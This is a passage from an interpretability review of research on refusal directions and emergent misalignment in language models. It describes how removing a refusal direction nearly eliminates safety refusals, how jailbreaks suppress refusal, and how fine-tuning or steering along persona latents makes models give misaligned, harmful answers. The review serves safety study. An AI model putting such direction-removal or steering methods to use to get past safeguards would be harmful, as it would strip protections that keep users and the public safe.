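controls refusal both when added and when removed. They found cones of up to five dimensions, and any cone with two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions.

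Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because removing one may change how strongly later layers activate the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that are unaffected by interventions on each other, and found several that control refusal.

These results are strong evidence against a unique refusal direction. They are weaker evidence that the model uses all of these directions in an ordinary refusal, because the search selected directions for their effect on refusal. Like the learned directions in the previous section, a direction found this way may affect refusal only by putting the model in an unusual state.

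The 2024 direction also affected more than refusal. Removing it from Gemma 2 9B lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, from 61.1 to 52.8. Removing the single direction that Wollschläger and colleagues optimized for fewer side effects lowered the score only to 56.7.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, for example when a question leaves out necessary information or asks for something the model can't do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma-2-9B, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety and content policy formed one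 cluster, and those for missing abilities or missing information formed another.

These differences almost disappeared under steering. Adding any of the directions made the model refuse more of the requests it should refuse and more of the harmless ones, with about the same trade-off. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for clarification. This is consistent with an SAE analysis in which many kinds of refusal shared a core of latents, while a larger number of specialized latents accounted for the differences in style.

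Steering can hide differences between directions, though. At the strengths used in the main comparison, the model refused almost everything, and any two directions that can do that will look alike. The pattern broadly held with weaker steering, although some directions for non-safety refusals took effect a little more gradually.

Removing the directions distinguished them better. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused about 0.3 to 0.5 of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities. Joad and colleagues balanced their test set so that the unmodified model refused half of the prompts it should refuse, so the removal may hardly have affected these other refusals. The 2024 claim that the direction is necessary therefore holds up for safety refusals but not for refusal in general.

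### Recognizing harm and refusing

The 2024 direction could represent either harm or refusal, because the harmful requests were also the ones the models refused. The same ambiguity arose earlier with honesty and formality.

According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at a token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at a token after the instruction. Their interventions showed that the two directions work separately. A model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. This agrees with Yin and colleagues' finding that some attention heads whose outputs lie along a refusal direction stay active during successful jailbreaks.

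If a model writes a phishing email, it may have failed to recognize the request as harmful, or it may have recognized the harm and complied anyway. A low value along the refusal direction fits both explanations. To tell them apart, the investigator needs a separate measure of whether the model judges a request harmful, and that measure must also work on harmless requests the model wrongly refuses. The distinction matters for the repair because teaching the model to recognize more phishing requests won't help much if it already recognizes them.

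### Persona latents in GPT-4o

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarizes their results. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a broader set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

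Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for what such training had changed inside GPT-4o. They compared 2.1 million SAE latents before and after training on 44 prompts, using the approach that preceded OpenAI's attribution method. They then took the 1,000 latents with the largest average increase and used steering to select the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

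The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activity also perfectly separated the study's misaligned models from its aligned ones.

The researchers propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious character because doing so makes those answers more likely, and the model then also shows that character's other behavior.

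The steering results strongly support the claim that the latent contributes to misalignment, but they don't show that it is the only cause, and other results in the same paper suggest it isn't. Different latents produced different kinds of misbehavior. Steering with the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehavior matched that of any single latent.

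The latent's activity also increased substantially when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, but misalignment appeared only at higher shares, between 25 and 75 percent depending on the kind of data. The latent is therefore a useful early warning, but a moderate rise in its activity isn't enough to produce misbehavior that the test can detect.

Wang and colleagues ranked latents by how much their activity had increased, which left out any that fine-tuning had weakened. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined those as well. The latent whose activity had fallen most seemed to represent the helpful assistant persona. Strengthening it again brought the misalignment score below 1 percent, a larger improvement than any other latent produced. The misalignment may therefore involve weakened latents as well as strengthened ones. OpenAI later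 used attribution to find a "provocative" latent that can also be used to control the same behavior.

### Do different training sets share a direction?

In *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues made the stronger claim that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets develop very similar misalignment directions. Li, Dai and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), describe the reported similarities as mostly above 0.8. The 2025 study also used these directions to suppress misbehavior across models, which is better evidence for a shared cause than similarity alone.

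Li and colleagues suspected that the format of the training data caused some of the similarity between directions. In the bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, a user asks for advice and an assistant gives it. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial training had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In a Qwen model, training on the same bad medical advice rewritten as code gave a direction with a similarity of only 0.46 to the original.

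Li and colleagues then removed directions from the Olmo model they had trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48 to 1.30 percent, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28 percent. The 2025 result may well hold for datasets that resemble each other, but these findings are strong evidence against a universal misalignment direction.

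Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data. They measured how far each test prompt was from the training data in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehavior. That figure probably overstates how well distance predicts any one answer, because they averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer's result.

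They also argue against the persona explanation, because models that were only told to act evil showed almost no such correlation on average (−0.08). But the correlation ranged from −0.66 to 0.69 across four models, so I don't think the average rules out a persona that some prompts activate more strongly than others.

### Partial necessity in Qwen2.5

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, ran a similar removal test with a random control. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, after which 21.4 percent of its answers to eight unrelated questions were misaligned. They computed a persona direction from the difference between the model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Removing this direction from a band of layers lowered the misalignment rate to 9.8 percent without making the answers less coherent. Removing a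 random direction left the rate near 22 percent, so the drop wasn't a general effect of disturbing the model.

The direction is therefore partially necessary, since the model gives about half as many misaligned answers without it. Comparing the rates with and without the direction on each question would show whether it is essential for some questions and irrelevant to others.

The remaining 9.8 percent doesn't establish a second cause. The estimated direction may be slightly wrong, or later layers may have restored the signal. Removing the direction at every layer lowered the rate to 3.1 percent, as expected if later layers had been restoring it. But this also made the answers less coherent, and the study counts incoherent answers as not misaligned, so incoherence may account for some of the further drop.

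Drake and Eberstadt also tried removing the direction they had found in a model trained on insecure code, and this did not eliminate the medical model's misbehavior. The geometry suggests why. If two directions have a cosine similarity of $c$, removing one takes away only a share $c^2$ of a signal that lies along the other. Drake and Eberstadt estimated the similarity at 0.27, so about 93 percent of the medical signal would remain:

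$$1 - c^2 = 1 - 0.27^2 \approx 0.93.$$

The low similarity is only a rough guide, because it was measured after rescaling the activations to correct for dimensions that vary a lot in all text. Random variation between training runs doesn't explain it, since code directions from separate runs had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84.

The same arithmetic can't explain the result in Olmo. The similarity was −0.04, so removing the code direction should have left the medical signal almost unchanged, yet misalignment more than tripled. Perhaps the code direction was part of a mechanism that suppressed misaligned answers. Removing several random directions from the same model would show whether the increase was specific to the code direction.

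The training method also affects how much broad misalignment the same data produces. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code by updating all its weights, 0.3 percent of its answers were misaligned. The figure was 3.4 percent with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

### Adding the direction and replacing heads

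Drake and Eberstadt tested whether persona directions are sufficient to cause misalignment by taking them from one model and adding them to another that shared only its pretraining. On average, 2.83 percent of the second model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions. The effect seems real but small. The result covers only three training runs, because a fourth produced too few misaligned answers to define a direction.

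Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, found much larger effects. They computed the average difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, then added it to the original model's activations. Harmful output increased in all 16 categories they tested. Misalignment rose with steering strength at first, then fell as the text degenerated.

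Cao and colleagues test models mainly on harmful requests, so a model can score badly just by ceasing to refuse. Emergent misalignment is supposed to appear on ordinary questions. They also cite earlier work in which random vectors weakened refusal, which makes random controls especially important here. Their result is good evidence that these directions make a model less safe, but weaker evidence that the directions reproduce emergent misalignment specifically.

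Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared attention heads instead of shared directions. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, each on a different kind of harmful advice, and ranked 368 heads in each by how far they moved the activations toward the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. They then applied a removal patch, replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model.

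| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports recommendations | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads clearly contribute to the misalignment, because the random heads came from the same layers and coherence did not fall. But some misalignment remained without the selected heads, as with the persona direction. The test covered only nine prompts. All three datasets consist of advice, and a single model wrote the sample answers that the researchers used to find all three directions, which may have increased the overlap. The result therefore doesn't show whether a model trained on insecure code would rely on the same heads.

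### Blocking latents during training

If a few latents cause emergent misalignment, preventing training from strengthening them should prevent the misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. They selected 20 latents that could both produce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a fine-tuned one. Then they trained the original model on bad financial advice with an added penalty:

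$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{training}} + \lambda \sum_k \max\big(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{original}}\big)^2.$$

Here $z_k$ is the activity of latent $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula applies to latents that become more active with misalignment; the difference is reversed for those that become less active.

After one pass through the training data, 40 percent of answers were misaligned without the penalty, 21 percent with a moderate penalty and 2.8 percent with a very strong one. The very strong penalty also made 12 percent of answers incoherent. Across six kinds of harmful training data, penalizing the same 20 latents reduced misalignment by up to 95 percent, while the models still learned most of the narrow task. Penalizing random latents, or just those whose activity had changed most, reduced misalignment only partially or not at all.

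Misalignment returned when training continued for more passes, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations. The latents might have changed meaning, the model might have come to use other directions in or before the penalized layer, or later layers might have learned to produce the misaligned behavior without the penalized signal.

Misalignment returned even when the researchers froze the later layers, so changes in those layers were not necessary for it. Replacing the activation at the penalized layer with the original model's, at each token the model wrote, eliminated the misbehavior, so the signal must have been present by that layer. The researchers searched that layer again and found other latents that could control misalignment. Penalizing both sets of latents kept misalignment lower.

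This makes rerouting through other directions the best-supported explanation. The evidence against a change in the latents' meaning is weaker. The researchers checked that the SAE still reconstructed the activations well, but a latent could change role without making the reconstruction worse.

Blocking a latent during training tests whether training can produce the behavior another way. It doesn't directly test what an already trained model uses. The return of misalignment therefore refutes the claim that emergent misalignment always requires these 20 latents, but the first fine-tuned model may still have depended on them.

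Nadaf compared removing a persona subspace (a small group of directions) from Qwen2.5-14B during and after harmful fine-tuning. He found the subspace before any such fine-tuning, so it wasn't a product of that training. To find it, he had the model read identical answers as the words of either a reckless or a careful speaker. Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5 percent. Removing the persona subspace only after fine-tuning eliminated 36 percent of the misalignment.

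The zero is weak evidence because the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behavior in its training data. The intervention may have prevented it from learning to give bad answers of any kind. Nadaf also notes that the random subspace had the same number of dimensions but may have accounted for less of the activation, so the two edits may have differed greatly in size.

Pushing a model away from a persona direction during training can increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt did this in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model learning from bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24 to 50 percent, with an increase in all three training runs. Using random directions instead gave 15.5 to 19.4 percent. Drake and Eberstadt think training overcompensated for the push. The direction evidently affects what the model learns, but subtracting it during training would have been a harmful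 fix.

### Quick realignment and response length

Some early evidence suggested that emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, which reduced misalignment to 0.1 percent. Training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent. These results could mean that a few good examples switch off the internal cause.

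In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. In their initial results, the model appeared to realign within 40 safe examples and to stay aligned during the second round of risky training, as though the safe examples had made it immune.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared, and the second round of risky training could make the model misaligned again. The immunity had come from the difference in length, which had nothing to do with safety. The researchers don't establish how length had this effect. Longer answers may have changed the training itself, or they may have taught the model a style that the automated judge rated as safer. Testing whether the same judge scores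 short and long versions of equally bad answers differently would help distinguish these explanations.

The study also weakens a claim from earlier work, which had linked the onset of misalignment to an abrupt change of direction in the LoRA weights. Rao and colleagues saw such a change around step 200 of the first round, but it didn't coincide with a rise in misalignment, and they didn't see it again in later rounds.

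The steering and removal results don't depend on how quickly a model realigns, so none of this undermines them. But answer length might have affected realignment in GPT-4o, and Rao and colleagues didn't test this.

### Claims that survive

The table applies the ladder of claims from earlier in the investigation to both proposals.

| Claim | Refusal directions | Misalignment directions and latents |
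|---|---|---|
| They contribute | Survives | Survives, including against random controls |
| They are sufficient | Survives, for many different directions | Survives for steering, but the size of the effect varies widely |
| They are necessary | Survives for safety refusals, fails for refusal in general | Partly survives: removal after training cut misalignment by 36 to 71 percent in three studies |
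| They are the only cause | Fails | Fails |
| They mean what their label says | Uncertain, because recognizing harm and refusing are separable | "Persona" is plausible, but some directions also reflect the format of the training data |

The misalignment results come mostly from models that researchers deliberately made misaligned, with a known dataset and the original model available for comparison. Someone investigating an incident with an ordinary model would have to show that the direction was active in that run and that removing it in the same run changes the model's behavior.
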